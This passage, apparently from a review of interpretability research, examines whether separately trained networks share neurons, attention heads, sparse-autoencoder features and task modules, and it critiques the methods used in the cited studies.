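Two networks could agree perfectly on neighbours, links or distances and still have different modules, because their activity patterns could differ by a rotation, as those of the small networks A and C do. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument has the same limit, because it fixes only the inner products between activity patterns, which any rotation preserves. Two networks could therefore reach the predicted endpoint exactly and still divide the work among their units differently.

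Similarity scores also count activity whether or not the network uses it. For example, a layer may carry information about a photograph's background that no later layer uses. If two networks carry this information, their similarity score may rise, even though removing it would not change either network's answers.

Stitching experiments come closer to testing whether one network can use what another has computed. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained link, then check whether the combination still works. According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places. The combination performed well, especially when they joined the networks at an early layer, so the second network could evidently use the first one's output. But the link can mix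 the first network's units in any proportions before passing their activity on, so success doesn't require the two networks to have matching units.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. An internal state may correlate with many things at once. A pattern that appears whenever a network sees a dog may also appear for a horse in poor light, and the correlation alone doesn't show whether the pattern stands for dogs, for dogs and badly lit horses, or for some visual feature they share. Landau and Keren favour the view that what the pattern stands for depends on how the rest of the system uses it. They recommend studying activity during particular tasks and tracing which components act on which others, neither of which an alignment score can replace.

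## Neurons, attention heads and learned features compared across training runs

To find out whether two networks have matching parts, researchers take one part of a trained network, such as a neuron or an attention head, and search for its counterpart in a network trained from a different random start. Similarity scores for whole layers don't show whether individual parts match.

### Units in image networks

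In an early study, *Convergent Learning*, Li and colleagues (2015) compared four copies of an image network based on AlexNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers correlated each unit's activity with that of every unit in the same layer of another copy. They then paired the units, first allowing several to share a partner and then giving each its own.

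Some units had a counterpart in another network with a correlation close to 1, while for others the best match reached only about 0.3. In the first layer, 17% of units had no one-to-one partner above a modest threshold. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. A more general measure of dependence between units gave much the same pairs, so the choice of correlation probably didn't cause the mismatch. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share a core of features, while rarer features appear only in some runs.

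Some unmatched units may still belong to a shared group. One network might use six units for human faces and another five, so strict pairing would leave the sixth with an unrelated partner. Li and colleagues therefore predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. A moderate penalty hardly changed the error, so a few units predicted about as well as the whole layer. They inferred that small groups of units cover the same range of activity patterns in different networks but divide it along different axes, as the small networks A and C do. The predictions were much worse in later layers than in the first, so regrouping doesn't account for all the differences.

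### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did a similar search in language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They used five training runs for each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early model design from OpenAI. For each size, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one run with those of every neuron in the other four, across 100 million tokens of text.

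With tens of thousands of candidates, almost any neuron will have a fairly good match by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other run with random mixtures of them, which amounts roughly to a rotation, and searched again. Let $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ be the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of run $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ the correlation between neuron $i$ and the $j$-th mixture. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ over the set $M$ of other runs is

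$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

A high excess correlation means that single neurons in the other runs match neuron $i$ much better than random mixtures do. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

In the larger GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, and 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest larger models may have fewer universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than the smaller GPT-2.

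These low percentages contrast with the results of Kapoor and colleagues, who compared whole layers of Pythia-160M and found them closely aligned across seeds at every depth. The two studies used different measures, but together they suggest that two language models can have very similar overall activity even when few of their neurons match.

The universal neurons were consistent across runs. A neuron with a good match in one run usually had one in all the others, generally at a similar depth. Most were inactive on most text and responded strongly to something specific, and Gurnee and colleagues could sort many of them into families:

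- Some respond to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a universal neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.
- Others respond to the previous token, for instance when it contains a comma, or to a token's position in the text.
- Others follow grammar, such as negation or plurals, or a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada.

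The researchers also examined how neurons affect the output. One neuron lowers the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, which usually means a year. Another spreads probability more evenly across tokens but barely changes their ranking. A few appear to switch off attention heads by directing the heads' attention to the start of the text, where there is little information.

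Gurnee and colleagues also found regularities in how neurons affect the output, which don't depend on matching individual neurons. From about halfway through the larger GPT-2, neurons that promote a particular set of tokens became more common with depth. Near the end, neurons that suppress such sets became much more common instead. This pattern was nearly the same in all five runs, and five Pythia models of different sizes showed a similar one. The recurring proportions in the fly's mushroom body are a similar kind of regularity.

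In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) returned to the five runs of the smaller model and looked at three points during training. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through and 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one point were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for universality. At three quarters of training, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

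Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' output to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas removing non-universal neurons had little effect. They describe the non-universal group in one place as controls and in another as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. It would be very surprising if a model hardly changed after losing that many neurons, so the contrast needs replication. Universal neurons plausibly matter more than average, because Gurnee and colleagues found that they tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so such weights would normally persist only if they were useful.

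Two language models may detect the same properties of a text even if few of their neurons match. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, and the two models may combine these properties in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour.

### Attention heads in 26 model designs

Attention heads are larger components than neurons, and researchers often describe circuits in language models in terms of them. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of one over that token and the earlier ones, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. The weights for a whole text form a table with a row and a column for every token. When models from two training runs process the same text, their tables can be compared directly because the rows and columns refer to the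 same tokens.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used these tables to compare training runs of 26 small designs. They trained 24 of the designs 50 times each. These had two, four or eight layers, with eight or sixteen heads per layer, and half of them contained only attention heads, without the usual layers of neurons. They trained the other two designs, versions of the smaller GPT-2 with twelve layers of twelve heads, five times each. The designs came in pairs that differed only in the training algorithm.

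To score a head, they choose one run as the anchor and compare the head's tables with those of every head in the same layer of another run, averaging over 100 short texts. They keep the best match and repeat this for all the other runs. With $A_h^m(p)$ as the table of head $h$ in anchor run $m$ for text $p$, $P$ as the set of texts and $N$ as the number of runs, the stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\left(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_{h'}^{n}(p)\right)$$

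The cosine is 1 if two heads divide their attention identically and 0 if they never attend to the same token from the same position. The method searches all the heads in a layer, so their arbitrary numbering doesn't matter.

Middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in models with more layers, and in the eight- and twelve-layer models the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most matches were in the same layer, although heads in middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

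The score doesn't correct for chance, so 0.70 is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first. On a text of five tokens, they must agree about the first token, which can attend only to itself, and the second, whose previous token is the first. Their cosine is therefore 2/5, or 0.4, even though they do different jobs. On a text of 50 tokens, it is 2/50, or 0.04. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the fall occurs because the early tokens, where heads have few options, make up a smaller share of a longer text.

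Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same layer resembled one another more in early and late layers than in middle layers. When a layer has many similar heads, any of them may match well, which raises the score. Middle layers may therefore score as less stable because training runs differ more there, because their heads are more specialised, or both. A baseline from deliberately mismatched heads would help separate these explanations.

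### Damage and weight decay

To test whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues ablated each head in an anchor model and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, so the less stable heads were relatively more important in deeper layers. If this pattern holds, some of the most important heads in one model will be the hardest to find in another. But the evidence is weak. The researchers describe the correlations within layers as "small and somewhat noisy", and each is based on only 8 to 16 heads.

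The effect of weight decay is better supported. Layers with larger weights in the part of the attention head that determines what it looks for tended to be less stable, which suggested that keeping weights small might help. The researchers had trained half of the designs with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and the other half with AdamW, which adds weight decay by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. AdamW hardly changed accuracy, but it clearly raised stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the designs that had only attention heads. The gains were small in shallow models with neurons.

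This comparison is an experiment, so it is better evidence of a cause than the correlation with weight size. It also shows that a choice with almost no visible effect on performance can change how far separately trained models develop the same parts. The result fits a proof by Theiss and colleagues that choosing the smallest weights can leave a simple network with only one geometry, though the proof doesn't cover attention heads.

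Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, is more stable than the heads. This would help explain how models with different heads make similar predictions, since the differences could cancel out in the total. But they scored the heads by their attention tables and the residual stream by CKA, which ignores rotations. The two scores aren't on the same scale, so a higher score for the residual stream doesn't show that it varies less between runs. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can also be high by chance in wide layers. A fairer test would apply one measure to both, for instance by comparing the heads' outputs with CKA and correcting both scores for chance.

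### Heads that attend to the previous token

The scores from Bali and colleagues cover all heads, whatever they do. Trott instead followed one kind of head, the kind that attends to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 410 million weights, and gave them ten English stories at 16 points in training. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a text of $n$ tokens is the average attention from each token to its predecessor:

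$$\frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

In every seed, at least one head began to specialise in the previous token around step 1,000, after the model had read about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest score in each model over time explained 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

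The location of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest appeared in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others. Their positions varied more between models of different sizes, although attention to the previous token tended to be strongest in the middle layers and weaker in later ones.

The training procedure may partly explain the consistent timing. All the models came from the same family and were trained on the same data, so the change might not occur at the same step under a different procedure. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which he notes is necessary but not sufficient for showing what they contribute to the model's predictions.

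An attention head can also appear more specialised than it is. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models use a clue word to distinguish between the senses of a noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, one head in the third layer directed on average 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun to the word before it, and ablating the identified heads impaired the model's ability to distinguish the senses. But the heads in this model were sensitive to the clue's position and part of speech, so a head that seems to specialise in word senses may partly be attending to whichever token comes before. In the 410-million-weight model, several heads kept attending to the clue under more varied conditions. Comparisons of heads across seeds therefore need varied test sentences, because otherwise two heads with different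 jobs may appear to match.

### Induction heads and the map of a tiny model

Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again. A previous-token head marks the activity at "cat" with the information that "the" came before it. An induction head in a later layer can then use that information to find "cat" when it processes the second "the".

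*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared this circuit in four seeds of a tiny transformer with three million weights and two layers of eight heads. The seeds differed in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Earlier work had identified the relevant heads in each seed, including one that attends mainly to the current token. The numbers in the table are the heads' arbitrary labels, from 0 to 7 in each layer.

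| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

All four seeds have the circuit, but two of them use two heads of each main kind, while the others use one. Similarly, two flies may share a cell type but have different numbers of those cells. The arrangement of heads across layers is less informative, because an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so in a two-layer model each can go in only one layer.

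Wang and colleagues then mapped how all 16 heads contribute to predicting different tokens. They used a measure called susceptibility, which roughly records whether small changes to a head's weights that increase the model's overall error also increase its error on a given token. If they do, the head supports that prediction, and if they reduce the error on that token, the head works against it. The researchers calculated 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for each of about 260,000 tokens in context. They then used a program called UMAP to draw a flat map that places tokens with similar values close together.

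The finished map is long and thin, and the researchers compare it to a serpent. Word endings lie along one side, and the repeated sequences that induction heads predict lie along the other. Spaces that follow other spaces stick out like a fin. During training, the map thickened as the induction circuit formed and repeated sequences separated from other tokens.

The maps of all four seeds have this overall layout. Wang and colleagues conclude that chance determines which head does which job, but that the overall organisation is shared to some degree. They call this organisation a "body plan", by analogy with embryos.

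They judged this similarity largely by looking at the maps. They give no score for how closely two maps agree and no baseline for how similar the maps of unrelated models would look. UMAP can also distort large distances. In the seed they studied most closely, about 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers lies along one direction, which mainly separates tokens that most heads support from tokens that most heads oppose. Many models trained on the same text might therefore produce a long, thin map.

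Some of the numerical evidence supports a shared organisation. In all four seeds, the second most important direction of variation depends most on the heads in the induction circuit, whatever their labels. However, the spaces that form the fin separated from the body during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. The researchers didn't investigate why.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

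If neurons respond to mixtures of things, one can try to separate the mixtures before comparing networks. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Let $x$ be the activity of one layer for one token. Leaving out constant offsets, a common version computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f$$

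The first step turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. The second step uses the remaining numbers to compute $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$, and training adjusts both tables of weights to minimise the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each entry in $f$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in the layer's activity. Since only a few features are active at once, each often responds to something recognisable, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency.

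Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal the complete list of features a model uses. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

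Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. Paulo and Belrose paired these one-to-one across autoencoders, once by their columns in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and once by their rows in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

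A feature that makes sense to a person in one autoencoder may still be missing from another. One unshared feature responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

The language model didn't change in this experiment, so its training can't have caused the disagreement. If someone trains one autoencoder on each of two language models and 40% of the features match, the other 60% could come from differences between the models or from the autoencoders. The natural baseline is the agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

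This baseline depends on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders agreed less when they had more features or more active features per token, and agreed more when they were trained for longer. An older type of autoencoder, which uses a penalty to keep most features inactive, was also more consistent. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single setting can have a large effect. They trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-70m for each of three values of $k$, and counted a feature as stable if the other two autoencoders with the same $k$ each had a feature pointing in a similar direction.

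| Features allowed to be active per token ($k$) | Share of features in regular use | Share of features that were stable |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

A likely reason for the collapse at 256 is that the layer has only 512 units. With so many features available for each token, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activity in many ways, and little constrains it to any particular set. Unused features explain only part of the collapse, since just 16% of regularly used features were stable at that setting.

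The stable features seem to be real counterparts. For values of 64 and 128, Lim and colleagues found that matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with nearly zero for the second-best match. Features with many close neighbours in the same autoencoder were the most likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected features that point in isolated directions to recur most often, because every autoencoder would be forced to find them.

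Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a network's activity almost equally well and still learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

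### Features that don't recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one autoencoder had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every autoencoder, and a smaller group in almost none.

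The unstable features, which almost never recurred, were also less important. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more often to punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for the difference in frequency by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more harm, both to the reconstruction of the language model's activity and to the model's predictions when they fed the altered activity back into it.

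Although the unstable features differed from one autoencoder to the next, together they covered much the same region of the layer's activity. If activity varies within a plane and no direction stands out, many different pairs of axes can describe it, and the autoencoder's random starting values determine which pair it finds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect using artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual features within it. Li and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about groups of units in image networks, but there the axes differed between the networks themselves.

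Researchers can make autoencoders agree more, but some apparent improvements come from giving them the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in a widely used collection from the same random seed, which probably explains why another group could match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that raises agreement between autoencoders started from different seeds. It also attributes the reported stability of another design, the archetypal autoencoder, to shared starting weights.

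These results don't rule out similarities between language models. Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that autoencoder features cover similar spaces even in different language models. According to Lim and colleagues, this similarity was strongest in the middle layers, where Bali and colleagues found attention heads to be least stable. The two findings are compatible, because different sets of heads can produce activity that covers a similar space.

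## Modules found in language models by tracing and damage

Only a few per cent of the neurons in a language model have a close counterpart in a model from another training run, but the two models could still have the same modules. Both might use one group of neurons for grammar and another for arithmetic, even if the individual neurons in those groups don't match. To test this, researchers trace which neurons contribute to each ability, damage those neurons and measure which other abilities get worse. They can then compare the results across models.

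In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 46 tasks expected to engage one of four human brain networks: those for language, multiple demands, theory of mind and physical events. In the models, tasks assigned to the same human network shared many neurons, while those assigned to different networks relied mostly on different neurons.

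### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers. In one arithmetic task, the model completes "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", whose answers are 101 and 102. Both prompts require the model to read digits and recognise a sum, so most neurons should respond similarly to them. A neuron that responds differently may carry information that determines which answer the model gives. A brain localizer also compares responses to two conditions, but those conditions usually differ much more.

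A neuron can respond differently to the two prompts without affecting the answer. One could test its effect by running the model on the first prompt, giving the neuron the activity it had for the second, and measuring how far the model's preference moves from 101 towards 102. This direct test, called activation patching, needs a separate run for every neuron, and the six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind that Han and colleagues examined. Attribution patching estimates the result for all of them at once:

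1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity of each neuron $i$, which is $z_i$ for the first prompt and $z_i'$ for the second.
2. Measure the model's preference $L$ for the right answer to the first prompt, which is its score for 101 minus its score for 102.
3. Work backwards through the network, as in training, to find how much $L$ would change for a small increase in each neuron's activity. This quantity is the gradient, $\partial L/\partial z_i$.
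4. Multiply the difference in activity by the gradient:

$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, so giving it the second prompt's activity should lower the preference for 101 by about 0.3. A neuron with a gradient of zero scores zero, however differently it responds to the two prompts. A neuron therefore scores high only if it is sensitive to the change in the input and also influences the output. Lange and colleagues had found that grouping units by sensitivity to the input gives very different clusters from grouping them by influence on the output.

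The calculation assumes that a neuron's effect grows linearly, which is often untrue for large changes. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) consider a basic version of the method often inaccurate, so in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* they calculated gradients at several points between the two inputs. Han and colleagues kept the simpler version, citing a benchmark on which it came close to the best methods, and checked its results by damaging the neurons.

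For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1%. They considered only the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and left out attention heads. They measured activity only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

### Overlap between tasks

The 46 tasks fall into four domains. Eight are about language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty are about formal reasoning: arithmetic, logic, computer code and simple operations on lists of numbers. Nine are about physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine about social reasoning, such as how someone feels after public praise. For each model, Han and colleagues used only the pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, and dropped any task where fewer than 60% of pairs met this standard (guessing would give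 25%).

The models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have 24 to 123 billion weights. Their developers released them in 2024 and early 2025, so they are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

The overlap between tasks $A$ and $B$ is the number of neurons that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

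Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Across the six models, same-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as different-domain overlap.

The 3.0% may look like almost nothing, but the sets are tiny, and random sets of this size would overlap far less. If each task selected a fraction $p$ of the $N$ neurons at random, two sets would share about $p^2N$ neurons, and the expected overlap would be

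$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

With $p = 0.001$, this is about 0.05%. Tasks from different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. In Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, each task's set has 1,769 neurons. The average overlaps correspond to about 390 shared neurons for tasks in the same domain and 90 for tasks in different domains, compared with two for random sets.

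Random selection is a weak baseline, because some neurons probably affect almost any answer and would appear in many sets. The domains would still share those neurons, so the four domains are far from separate. Tasks within a domain also differ, since two tasks in the same domain share on average less than a quarter of their top neurons.

Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group the tasks by their overlaps, without giving it the tasks' domain labels. They compared its groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The index was 0.78. The algorithm had to produce exactly four groups, so this result supports how the tasks are divided among the four domains but doesn't show that they naturally form four groups.

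### Damage within and across domains

For the damage experiment, Han and colleagues interfered with the top neurons from one task while the model did another. They gave each neuron the activity it would have had for the other prompt in the pair. For example, while a model judged whether a rubber duck floats, they would set its top addition neurons to their values for an iron chain. If those neurons help to judge buoyancy, the answer should move towards "sinks". The researchers didn't set the neurons to zero because a neuron may never be at zero in normal use, and an unnatural value can disrupt a model whatever the neuron does.

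Across all 2,070 pairs of different tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the figures for each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on its own tasks from damage to its own neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks from damage to its neurons | Loss on its own tasks from damage to other domains' neurons |
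|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Evidence from selective damage supports separate modules most strongly for language and formal reasoning. Damaging language neurons lowers scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and barely affects scores on non-language tasks. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Damaging neurons from other domains lowers scores on social tasks nearly half as much as damaging social neurons does, and neither of the two comparisons for social reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

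The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average same-domain overlap from 12.9% to 11.4% and the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

The size of the loss also depends on the kind of damage. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value for the other prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas a stroke only removes tissue. Replacing the activity with its average over many texts is closer to a stroke. When Han and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-32B, scores on a domain's own tasks fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.9 for social reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning. Scores on tasks in other domains fell by about 0.6 points. The damage was still selective, but the model kept most of its performance without any one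 task's top neurons.

Selectivity also weakens as the researchers include more neurons. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally. The chance values come from the formula for random sets.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
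|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The most influential neurons are therefore the most specialised, and many of the less influential ones serve several domains. At 5%, the neurons for tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as those for tasks from the same domain.

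To illustrate the selectivity, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons disabled, the model still gave the right physics but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were disabled instead. Neurologists look for this pattern in patients. However, the example is only one question, and the researchers had to disable 5% of neurons to make the effect visible.

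### What the models agree on

To compare models, Han and colleagues listed the overlaps of all the task pairs in each model and checked whether different models ranked them in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this agreement. Take any two task pairs, such as addition with logic and addition with buoyancy. If both models show more overlap for the same one, the comparison is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant comparisons, and leaving ties aside,

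$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The average tau between models was 0.70 for overlaps, so two models agreed on about 85% of comparisons. For the losses after damage it was 0.59, or about 80% agreement. Some of this agreement exists because same-domain pairs tend to rank above cross-domain pairs in every model. Calculating tau separately for the two kinds of pair would show whether the models also agree on the rankings within each kind.

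Tau compares relations between tasks and ignores where neurons are located, so two models could score 1 even if the arithmetic neurons were early in one and late in the other. Comparisons of representational geometry also ignore the identity of the units. But overlaps, unlike geometry, depend on how a network divides work among its units. The small networks A and C have the same geometry, but judging colour and judging shape use different units in A (zero overlap) and the same two units in C (complete overlap). Agreement on overlaps is therefore evidence of a shared division of work, which similarity scores for whole layers can't provide.

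Averaged over the six models, the top neurons of all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers, and only language neurons were common in the early ones. Han and colleagues suggest that models parse a sentence first and then reason about it. The choice of prompts may also contribute to this pattern. In several language tasks, the word that differs between the prompts comes right before the answer, for instance "this" or "these" before a noun, so neurons in early layers at that position can respond to it immediately. In most of the reasoning tasks, the change comes earlier in the prompt, and neurons at later positions can respond only after attention heads have passed the information along.

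### Shared vocabulary, prompts and training text

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore reflect a prompt's topic rather than the kind of reasoning it needs. Han and colleagues offer two replies.

One is a comparison with the smallest GPT-2, which did well on the language tasks but almost never answered both versions of a reasoning problem correctly, usually preferring the same answer for both. If vocabulary alone produced the four groups, they should appear in GPT-2 too, but it showed only a division between language and everything else. Without the language tasks, same-domain overlap was just 1.6 times cross-domain overlap, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

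This is useful evidence, but GPT-2 is a poor control. It has 124 million weights, about 1/200 as many as the smallest of the six models. Only about 37 neurons make up 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. A large model stopped early in training, before it could do the reasoning tasks, would be a better control.

The other reply is to group the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and see whether the four domains appear. Han and colleagues tried four measures of similarity. The adjusted Rand index was 0.12 for shared words, 0.04 for the input codes that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens, 0.36 for a standard set of word meanings, and 0.39 for a model of sentence meaning, all well below the 0.78 from the neurons. When the researchers predicted neuron overlap from prompt similarity, knowing whether two tasks belonged to the same domain still improved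 the prediction. But the coefficient for domain was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for the other measures. Sentence meaning therefore probably accounts for a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

Some tasks might also share neurons because their prompts end alike, since the researchers recorded activity only at the end of the prompt. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which two solved examples precede the case to be judged. Arithmetic provides some evidence against this explanation, because sums written in symbols and sums spelled out in words use the same neurons. Three of the social tasks also use a template with two examples, so one could check whether they overlap more with the physical tasks or with the other social tasks.

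The evidence that the models resemble the human brain is weaker than the evidence that they resemble each other. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks according to what neuroscientists believe each network does, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks on people in a scanner. The models therefore group the tasks much as a theory of the brain does, but whether brains would group them the same way has not been measured.

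All six models are transformers that learned to predict text, and their training texts probably overlap substantially. Two of the models are from Mistral and two are versions of Qwen2.5. Their agreement could come from the structure of the text, from the transformer design or from a more general advantage of modules. Han and colleagues favour the last explanation. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and separate neurons would keep these computations from interfering. They would also let a model learn more about one subject without overwriting another. The study didn't test this explanation, but it does show that modules can arise without the energy costs that brains face.

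Han and colleagues also did not compare repeated training runs of one model. The six models give similar results despite differing in size, training data and developer, so a new random seed alone would be unlikely to destroy the four groups. Repeated runs would still provide a benchmark, much as repeated scans of one mouse did for Bergmann and colleagues. Without them, it is unclear how much of the gap between a tau of 0.70 and a perfect 1 comes from differences between models and how much would appear between any two runs of the same model.

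### Units found with a brain localizer

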